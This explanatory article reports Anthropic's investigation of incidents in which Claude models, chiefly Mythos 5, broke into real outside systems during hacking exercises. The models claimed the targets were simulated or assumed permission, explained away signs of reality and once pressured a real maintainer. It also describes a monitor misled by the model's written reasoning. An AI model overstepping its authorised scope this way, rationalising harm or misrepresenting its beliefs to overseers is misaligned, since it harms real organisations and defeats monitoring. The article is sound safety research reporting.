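When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew its admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when questioned, it dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

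Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That assumes the model had a settled belief to report. It may instead have worked out an answer each time from the wording of the question and the text before it. Models frequently responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?", so treating any one answer as the model's view is risky.

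### Re-running the model with edited evidence

Resampling tests for a belief by measuring its effect on behavior. The researchers return to a chosen point in the transcript, change what the model has just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 acted as it did only because it thought its targets were simulated, signs that they were real should have made it act that way less often.

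The researchers inserted details, such as security certificates, that made the internet look more real or more fake. They did this at two points, while the model was exploring the systems it could reach and just before it committed to its plan. The table shows the results from the second point.

| Version of the transcript | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
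|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | About 11% | About 45% |
| With signs of the real internet | 88% | About 45% |
| With signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. If both columns describe the same re-runs, Mythos 5 both wrote that its target might be real and acted outside the exercise in at least about a third of them, because 88% and 45% add up to 133%. In one passage, it wrote that the site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and ended with "proceeding regardless".

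A blunter edit did change its behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went through with its original plan, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to carry it out. The model's view of its targets therefore somewhat influenced its actions, but apparently only when no doubt remained. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission, much as OpenAI's models sometimes assume they may do whatever nobody has clearly forbidden.

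The researchers also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the message came last in the transcript, in 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and in 40% when three did.

Anthropic calls this message a reminder, but the original prompt set no such limit, so the test doesn't show that Mythos 5 had forgotten a rule. The turns after the message apparently came from the original run, so the model was continuing a transcript in which it had already ignored the message. Anthropic suspects that a similar momentum affected how the model interpreted new evidence. OpenAI's agent may have lost track of the Slack rule in the same way.

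Independent evidence comes from a separate incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm.

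Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

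Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more of the responsibility on the people who set up such tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That explains why a model would attack something, but not why Mythos 5 would continue after acknowledging that its target might lie outside the exercise.

### Signs of doubt in the activations

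These experiments can't show what the model represented when it wrote that its environment was simulated. To look for doubts the model hadn't written down, the researchers used NLAs, which describe activations in words but often invent details, and a tool called the template lens.

The template lens starts from the activations that come just before a given word in a large collection of text. Their average serves as a template for that word, and researchers compare new activations with it:

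score for a word = similarity between the activation and the word's template

A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state resembles its usual state just before it writes that word, even if it then writes something else.

Anthropic found raised scores for words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model wrote no such words in those sentences. But the difference is small, and single words can't show what the model was uncertain about. It may have doubted that its next step would work, for example.

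Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't mention whether it was.

Some of these descriptions are ambiguous. One was that a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page belonged to a real company or only that it worked. The model was also reading text from real websites, so a description may reflect the text itself rather than the model's conclusion about it. It would help to know how often the same signal appears when a model works in an actual simulation.

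The researchers then examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They generated five sets of NLA descriptions for each answer, and counted the answer as a likely rationalisation if at least three sets showed signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. 103 answers (4%) met this standard. For example, one description referred to "building a justification for continuing".

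Anthropic itself gives a harmless explanation, which is that the NLA may simply have described the text. In these answers, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards.

Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. Both tools suggest that Mythos 5 was less confident than it claimed, but the template lens produces only single words and NLAs can produce false details. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. They trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than either tool, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to be careful with new tools, but written reasoning misled the company in July.

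Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what counts as a belief in a model. Mythos 5 asserted for most of the run that its targets were simulated, which is enough if a belief is whatever a model keeps asserting. The evidence is much weaker if a belief has to guide action, because the model kept acting at about the same rate when it had far more reason to doubt that the targets were simulated. The claim seems more like an interpretation that allowed Mythos 5 to continue than a conclusion that led it to act.

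### Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to find the secret information in the intended system, the model came across the real company's website and described it in its reasoning as real, with real users. It attacked the company in all four runs in which it found the site.

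When the researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 during one of these attacks, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and it never said it wasn't. In 75% of answers, it also said it was authorised to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. The question hints at the right answer, so this doesn't prove that the model had known all along. But the model could work out the limits of its permission when someone raised them. It questioned those limits unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

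| Information added to the transcript | Re-runs in which the model accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, almost always only to read |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These results are easier to interpret than those for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was dealing with a real company that had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, and evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, as we would expect if it interpreted the situation the way it wrote.

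### A research model that stopped

The third model was unreleased, and Anthropic considers it about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and tests to work out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a complete replica and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, which it took for another contestant's target. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

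In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, since the newest of the three models had behaved best. Resampling weakened that argument. When the researchers re-ran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

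The model's written conclusion strongly affected its behaviour. It always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

The fault seems to lie in how it reached that conclusion. A separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece described 66% of it as signs of the real internet, while the model itself described 31% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted bias when asked, conceding the point at least partly every time. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its mind about whether the internet was real.

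The model may have kept going partly because it had no way to give up. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, while breaking into outside systems that it described as part of the exercise.

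The prompts were similar, but the models' interpretations failed in three different ways.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What went wrong | What stopped the original attack in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It explained away signs of the real internet, and acted even when it acknowledged them | A flat statement that the system was real |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real and part of the exercise | It assumed that it had permission | A message forbidding access |
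| Research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | It tested whether the internet was real but misjudged the results | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |

An investigator with only the prompts and a list of the damage could not have told these failures apart. A clearer rule about scope might have prevented Opus 4.7's failure, but Mythos 5 could disregard such a rule within a few turns.

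### What training may have contributed

Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. One possibility is that models train largely in simulated environments, so they learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless or dishonest acts as acceptable because a website or application was not real. For example, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

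The model was right about the simulation in those cases. The behaviour also became less common during training, so training doesn't appear to have simply rewarded it.

Anthropic is more confident about its omission of some training tasks it had designed. A legitimate obstacle made these tasks impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it for release. It now considers that choice a mistake.

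In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. They scored its reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The test therefore can't show whether a model recognised the simulation or would have said the same about the real internet.

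### How far to trust written reasoning

Opus 4.7's written reasoning was a good guide to what would stop the attack, but Mythos 5's misled both the researchers and an automated monitor. The monitor is another Claude model, which Anthropic uses to search transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When the researchers tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When they removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

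With the research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident only when it could read the reasoning, because the model had noticed the harm and written about it there. An operator could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any transcript where the two verdicts differ.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

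Training can make written reasoning less reliable too. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and it has since added safeguards.

Outside investigators may be able to test Anthropic's new account. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release and noticed that the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. By September, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended.

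METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by early December. In October, it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but that review relies solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can examine the model's written reasoning, but checking the template lens and NLA results would require access to the model's activations.
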